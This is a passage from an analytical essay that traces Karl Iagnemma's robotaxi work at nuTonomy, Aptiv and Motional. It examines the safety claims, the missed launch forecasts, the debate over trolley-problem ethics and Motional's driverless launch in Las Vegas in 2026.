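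The rating is weak evidence of how people would feel with nobody at the wheel, because passengers who disliked the idea could decline the ride and those who accepted had a safety driver in front of them. Iagnemma told Affectiva that the safety drivers were generally "not even touching the wheel". Edelstein, who rode in the cars that January, described more human driving in Digital Trends' *Lyft and Aptiv’s self-driving car program has come a long way*. He wrote that the safety drivers always drove on hotel and casino property, where most riders wanted to go, so on many short trips a person was in control much of the time. On one demonstration ride, the driver also had to take over at a construction zone that was new to the system.

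### Other cities, rare events and the human backup

Ed Bernardon of Siemens asked Iagnemma about all three in December 2019. The notes omit Iagnemma's replies, but he and Beijbom had already discussed much of the same material at MIT.

Iagnemma called Singapore "close to the ideal case", apart from its jaywalkers, torrential rain and constant construction. Las Vegas was warm and only moderately dense, "but it's Vegas". Aptiv also scored cities on their regulations and on whether enough people there used ride services to bring in revenue, because good driving conditions alone did not make a city worth entering.

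Iagnemma said that rare events, or corner cases, are the ones a car absolutely has to get right. In one answer, a speaker who was evidently Beijbom explained how engineers can train for objects they have hardly ever recorded, such as a piano in the road. They take a three-dimensional model of a piano, calculate how the lidar's beams would bounce off it and add those points to a real scan. The method takes little effort and works for any object someone thinks of in advance.

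The speakers described the human backup as a remote operator whom a car could contact when its software could not determine what to do next. This would help a car that had stopped, but not one that had failed to detect a pedestrian, because the software would not register a problem and call for help.

### The trolley problem

Iagnemma also wrote an article called *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. His World Economic Forum author page, *Karl Iagnemma*, lists it without a date, but the biography there still places him at Aptiv, which suggests late 2017 to early 2020. The article opens with the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about a driver who cannot stop a runaway trolley before it hits five people and, in the usual version, can save them only by steering it into one other person. Iagnemma thought the debate had gone wrong, as is clear from the title, and in 2016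 he had told Ackerman that nuTonomy had no procedure for such choices.

Others gave detailed reasons for setting the puzzle aside. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), called extreme situations a distraction. He argued that the hard questions come up in ordinary places such as crosswalks, where a whole city has to agree on how to balance people's interests. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argued that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know about what would happen next.

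The best reply is Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), which argues that trolley cases would matter even if no car ever met one. A simplified case can show which features of an action matter morally, just as the ideal gas law is useful even though no real gas is ideal. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks that demands too much, so the difference between killing people and letting them die must also matter.

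Keeling thinks trolley cases are relevant even though the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. When it is uncertain whether a pedestrian will step out, a car can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and choose the action with the highest total. Sensors help estimate the probabilities, but people have to decide the values, and trolley cases are a way to test them.

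That is a good answer to anyone who calls trolley cases irrelevant, and it applies to nuTonomy's rulebooks, which rank some harms above others. Keeling concedes that trolley cases will not help engineers build cars that crash less often. The cases also do not settle who should rank the harms. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* sides with Himmelreich and argues that countries need political agreement and suitable laws before driverless cars arrive.

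### Forecasts for 2020, 2022 and 2025

Iagnemma told Affectiva that early optimism had given way to a "much clearer sense" of when the technology would arrive. Aptiv expected to run its first truly driverless cars in 2020, without paying customers and somewhere much simpler than the Las Vegas Strip. It expected to carry paying customers in driverless cars in 2022, but only in certain cities. Motional, which took over the work, missed the 2022 target.

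The company's slides from the same period went much further. Aptiv (2019), a presentation that the Transportation Research Board keeps online, forecasts "50-100 cities with large AV fleets" by 2025. The cover is dated June 2019, but a footer refers to a lunch for city officials on 9 January. This version is probably from June, because it counts more than 50,000 rides and Iagnemma had given a figure of just over 30,000 in his January lecture. The slides name no presenter and credit the forecast to the company ("nuTonomy estimates"), and nothing shows that Iagnemma made it himself.

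It is hard to reconcile with what he did say. If Aptiv carried its first paying driverless passengers in 2022, the industry would have had about three years to put large fleets in at least 50 cities. A few months earlier, Iagnemma had told the MIT students that nobody had settled how to revalidate a car for even one new city.

Iagnemma was still optimistic enough to take on a bigger job. When he recorded Autonocast's *Karl Iagnemma of Aptiv* at CES in January 2020, he was about to lead Aptiv's venture with Hyundai. Aptiv had promised its first driverless cars for that year.

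## Motional and after, 2020 to 2026: the driverless promise, the delay and the look back

The coronavirus pandemic gave Iagnemma a new argument for driverless taxis. On 11 August 2020 he spoke with Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, at an event on self-driving cars. Axios' *A conversation on the future of autonomous vehicles* quotes him saying that 70% of people had told Motional that the risk of infection strongly influenced how they travelled. He said that safety used to mean avoiding crashes, and now "it's also about minimizing the risk of infection".

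A driverless taxi removes one person from the car, but it doesn't remove what the previous passenger left behind. Motional's cars still had safety drivers, so they lacked even that advantage. Motional also sponsored the event, and Axios gives no details of the survey.

### Permission from Nevada

In a more important announcement on 17 November, Motional's *Earning our Driverless License* (2020), Iagnemma said that Nevada had given the company permission to remove the driver. He promised that Motional would go fully driverless on public roads "in the coming months". First it would finish a self-imposed period of testing with an outside safety assessor, whom he did not name. The testing covered many thousands of miles on public and private roads, and would include driverless runs before the end of the year, but only on closed courses.

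Aptiv had forecast its first driverless cars for 2020, in a setting much simpler than the Las Vegas Strip. Only a generous reading of that forecast would include a closed course.

Iagnemma also wrote that Motional's cars would be safer drivers "than even skilled professionals". That is a much higher standard than the company set for its own tests.

### The tests Motional set itself

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2021) explains the testing in detail. The US Department of Transportation encourages companies to publish these documents because existing vehicle standards do not cover hazards particular to driverless systems. Publication is voluntary, and each company assesses its own safety.

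Motional divided development into three stages and required more testing before each.

| Stage | Person responsible for stepping in | Simulation beforehand | Closed-course tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A safety driver behind the wheel | Recorded sensor data replayed through new software; virtual scenarios for planning and control | Detecting objects; simple and then harder manoeuvres |
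| Prototype | An "AV steward", not behind the wheel, who can stop the car | Replays of key events from the road; faults deliberately introduced into safety-critical hardware | More driving behaviour; backup systems; emergency braking |
| Taxi service | Nobody | The most simulated driving of any stage, including automated searches for unknown dangers | Possibly checks of every part of the system |

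A car in the middle stage is driverless in that nobody sits behind the wheel, but it still needs a person to stop it when it meets something it cannot handle. Iagnemma had argued for starting with taxis because the operator would save the cost of a person in each car, and only the last stage would bring that saving.

The tests cover two kinds of danger. A part can break, as when a sensor stops working. Or every part can work as designed and the car can still do something dangerous because its designers never foresaw the situation. Engineers can write tests for known dangers. For unknown ones, Motional relied on randomized simulations and on driving enough ordinary miles to show that such dangers were rare. According to the assessment, the industry had not agreed on how to define an unknown danger or how rare it had to be.

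Motional's minimum target was for its cars to be safer than the average human driver, with high statistical confidence. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could meet the target and still drive worse than a good taxi driver.

### What rides with a safety driver can show

Iagnemma's letter at the front of the assessment is much more confident than the pages that follow. He wrote that Motional's work ensured that its vehicles were "as safe as or safer than human drivers", and cited more than a million autonomous miles with "zero at-fault incidents". The validation chapter describes that level of safety as something the company still aimed to demonstrate.

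A million miles is far too few to demonstrate it for deaths. By the calculation behind the 275-million-mile estimate, a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death could have a true death rate of up to about 3/*n* per mile. For a million miles, that upper limit is about 300 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 275 times the American rate. The record is better evidence on minor collisions, which are far more common, but the letter does not compare Motional's collisions with those of human drivers.

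The record also depends on when Motional started counting. In the letter, Motional claims credit for the world's first robotaxi pilot, presumably nuTonomy's in Singapore, where one of nuTonomy's cars hit a lorry in October 2016. nuTonomy blamed its own software. Motional either left that collision out of the million miles or did not consider the car at fault, but it does not explain which in the letter.

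The larger problem is that Motional's record measures the software and the safety driver together, because the company told its drivers to take over well before anything dangerous happened. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* says the company was "unable to directly observe" what the car would have done in a potentially dangerous situation without the driver. For example, if a cyclist swerves in front of the car and the safety driver brakes, the company records no collision, whether the software was about to brake or had not detected the cyclist.

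Motional tried to recover some of the missing evidence. After a takeover, engineers could rerun the software on the recorded sensor data and simulate the seconds that followed. This should show fairly well whether the software had detected the cyclist. It is less reliable for judging whether the car and the cyclist would have collided, because the engineers have to guess what the cyclist would have done next.

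The company also tested its backup systems in shadow mode, in which the main software drives and the backup only records when it would have braked. Engineers then look for times when the backup would have braked unnecessarily or failed to flag braking that was needed. This provides good evidence about one part of the car without risk to passengers, but it cannot show how often the whole car would crash.

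The assessment cites another RAND figure, that a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night for over 400 years to prove that it has fatal crashes less often than people do. At 25 miles an hour, those cars would cover 275 million miles in under 13 years. The 400-year estimate is presumably for a fleet that has some fatal crashes, whose rate must be measured precisely enough to compare with the human rate. No company could wait that long, so counting near-collisions and simulating takeovers was reasonable, but it did not justify the letter's claim that the cars were already as safe as human drivers.

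### The promise for 2023

According to All Global News, TechCrunch announced a session scheduled for 9 June 2021 in which Iagnemma and Chris Urmson of Aurora would discuss the history of the field, its current challenges and their hopes for the future.

Iagnemma made his most specific promise that November, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in Boston. Reilly (2021) reported in *Motional's driverless taxi fleet will expand worldwide after Vegas 2023 launch* that Motional had given over 100,000 rides in Las Vegas without a fatal accident. Each car still had a vehicle operator with "hands off the wheel, monitoring the system". Iagnemma announced that Motional would "transition to a fully driverless service" with Lyft in 2023. The service would start in Las Vegas and then expand to many cities in North America and around the world.

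This was a year after the date Aptiv had given for carrying paying passengers in driverless cars. Iagnemma presented it as news and, at least in Reilly's account, did not mention the earlier date.

He spent more time on how to make passengers comfortable. Motional put a lot of effort into "that feel of a human-driven vehicle", he said, because it "goes a long way toward convincing people that the system is safe". For example, a taxi driver might notice a phone left on the seat and call after the passenger, so Motional's software scanned the car at the end of a trip and could alert the passenger.

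That is a useful feature, but it has nothing to do with how well the car drives. A familiar driving style is more relevant, since other drivers can more easily predict a car that brakes and turns as they expect. But passengers can feel safe in a dangerous car. In his lecture with Beijbom, Iagnemma had carefully distinguished feeling safe from being safe. In Boston he described how to persuade people that the car was safe, using evidence from rides with a person at the wheel.

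He was more cautious about what would happen if driverless cars succeeded. Reilly paraphrases him as saying that the cars were safer than human drivers, but that there would still be thousands of accidents if they replaced every human-driven vehicle, and that those accidents would severely damage the industry. In 2016 he had similarly told Ackerman that he expected the public to hold the cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

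### Parcels first, and the traffic cone

Regina Savage, Morgan Stanley's global head of automotive and mobility technology, who shared the stage with him, expected a different order. She thought some of the earlier deployments would be narrower, such as commercial vehicles carrying goods inside a geofence, because carrying televisions involves different barriers from carrying people. She conceded that this market was smaller than the one Motional wanted.

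Carrying televisions instead of people removes the risk to passengers and the need to win them over, but it doesn't make the vehicle any safer for a pedestrian crossing the road. Iagnemma said the engineering is hard "whether you're trying to operate a robo-taxi" or a large truck, which is true but only partly answers her. She was talking about which service could start first, and a company has more freedom to choose easy routes for deliveries than for passengers, who have their own destinations.

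Iagnemma had once been closer to her view. In 2017 he expected most people's first ride to be somewhere simpler than city streets. Motional later tried deliveries too, carrying thousands of meals in Los Angeles. But two other robotaxi companies, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, began charging for driverless rides in Las Vegas before Motional did, so choosing taxis does not explain why Motional was late.

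Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, raised a more basic problem four months before the conference. In Fortune's *Why the robotaxis of the future must be more than robots* (2021), she said that engineers "still cannot figure out how to make cars see the world around them" well enough to make the right decisions. She described a self-driving car that got stuck behind an orange construction cone. Laura Major, then Motional's technology chief, was a guest on the same podcast.

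The cone is an odd example of a perception problem, because in Cummings's account the car could not work out how to get around it, which sounds at least as much like a planning failure. nuTonomy had designed its rule hierarchy for obstacles like this one. But a hierarchy helps only if the car knows what is in front of it and where it can safely go, which was her main point. Motional's own assessment partly supports her, since the company was still looking for dangerous situations that nobody had thought of.

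### The change of plan in 2024

Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in December 2022, with vehicle operators in the cars. It repeated its goal of opening a driverless service to the public in 2023 but did not open one that year.

Iagnemma explained the new plan on 7 May 2024 in *A New Path for Motional*, a post on the company's website. He wrote that large-scale deployment "remains a goal for the future, not the present" (Motional, 2024). The company would put its resources into developing its core technology and making it work more generally, and give less priority to near-term commercial services and side activities. It would also cut staff across the business. The post did not give a new launch date or the number of jobs to be cut.

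Two years later, The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that Motional had paused its commercial operations entirely, cut roughly 40% of its workforce and been fighting for survival after Aptiv stopped funding it. In his post, Iagnemma thanked both shareholders for their support but did not mention the loss of Aptiv's funding. He published it after details of internal meetings had leaked online, according to IoT World Today's *Motional Axes Jobs, Puts Driverless Taxi Rollout on Hold*, so the company may not have chosen when to break the news.

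He said he was waiting because the technology had to develop further and the business case had to be clear. He does not say in the post which was the bigger obstacle. The two are hard to separate, because putting more cars on the road while the software still needed a safety driver could easily have increased Motional's losses. By that reasoning the pause was sensible, but it would have been just as sensible in 2021, when he promised to expand around the world.

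Judging by the number of rides, the business had also hardly grown. Iagnemma counted "well over 100,000" in Las Vegas by November 2020. The 2024 post again gave more than 100,000, and by December 2026 the total for the company's earlier pilots was more than 130,000, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). These are rounded minimums, so the real increase could be somewhat larger, but it is still very small for six years in a busy tourist city.

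Motional did no testing in Boston in 2024. In its report to Massachusetts, it said that operators took over in certain traffic situations because of "known limitations of the current state of AV software", and that the car would often have handled them by itself. nuTonomy had told the city almost the same thing in 2018. The wording may have been carried over from one report to the next, but it doesn't show how much the software had improved.

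Iagnemma became an adviser that September, four months after the post. Crowe reported that by June 2025, when Major went from interim to permanent chief executive, the company was preparing to launch its driverless service in 2026.

### Looking back from Vecna

Iagnemma kept speaking about transport after he moved to Vecna. Mass Competes' *Keeping Massachusetts Competitive in Mobility Innovation* lists him on a panel about how the state could keep its lead. In an April 2026 talk at the MIT Mobility Forum, he said that perception had become reliable and that the hard part was now expanding to new cities cheaply. He thought partners, regulation and finance mattered more than disputes over software design.

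This is close to the opposite of what Cummings had said about perception five years earlier. The growth of other companies' services supports him, though perception that is reliable enough for Las Vegas can still have trouble in a snowstorm. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by December 2026, but severe weather could force it to suspend service in places such as Denver, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026).

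Iagnemma's emphasis on partners and finance fits what happened to Motional, which lost Aptiv's funding and then most of its commercial business. Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, also blamed the group's late start in self-driving on slow cooperation between hardware and software developers. As Motional's former chief executive, Iagnemma has an obvious reason to prefer explanations other than the software, but Chung's account suggests that Iagnemma is at least partly right.

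Regulation is a less convincing explanation in Nevada, which let Motional remove its drivers in 2020. Charging for driverless rides required separate approval. Focal News reported that the state's transport authority gave this approval to an Uber subsidiary, Waymo and Tesla in August 2026, with limits on fleet size and a duty to report crashes. The need for this approval may have affected the exact launch date, but it cannot explain why Motional stopped its commercial work in 2024.

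The cost of adding a city is also hard to separate from software design, as Motional argued under Major. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at CES in January 2026 she described a system "somewhere in the middle" between many specialized models, which are effective but expensive, and a single end-to-end model, which is cheaper but performs worse. Motional planned to start with the specialized models and make them larger so that they would work in more situations.

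In its account of these larger models, Motional said relying only on an end-to-end system might solve 80% to 95% of the problem, which is not enough to remove the driver. It expected its own approach to need less work for each new city. Iagnemma had made the safety argument against a single model in his MIT lecture. Cost is another reason for companies to care about software design, because a car that needs months of engineering for every new city will be expensive however good the company's partners are.

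### Las Vegas, December 2026

Motional returned to Uber's app in Las Vegas on 13 March 2026, again with an operator behind the wheel, and said it expected to remove the operator by the end of the year. This time it met its target. It announced in *Put to the Test* that it had completed independent and partner safety reviews, and it began driverless commercial rides on 2 December.

The cars are electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s. They serve the casino pickup zones on the Strip, downtown Las Vegas and some popular shopping and community districts from noon to 10 p.m. every day. Only a handful were available at launch, Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. A spokesperson said Motional aimed to have hundreds of cars in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of the month, but that figure includes test cars.

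Passengers can get one of the driverless cars only through Uber, at the same fare as an ordinary ride. They can use the app's settings to raise their chances of getting one, or turn one down and wait for a human driver. A screen inside shows the traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles that the sensors have detected, much as Iagnemma suggested in 2019 when he said a car should show passengers why it acts.

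The launch came nearly three years after the end of 2023, in one city and with Uber instead of Lyft. Major would not say which cities were next. Zoox had been charging for rides in Las Vegas since August and Waymo since September, TechSpot reported. The day after the launch, Chung conceded that Hyundai was behind Tesla and its Chinese rivals but said it could close the gap in two years, according to Nam's *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026).

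By then, more than two years had passed since Iagnemma ran Motional. Major had worked with him since the company's founding, so he may deserve some of the credit for the launch. But Motional had revamped its driving system after the 2024 pause, so the launch is weak evidence that its 2021 software was close to ready.
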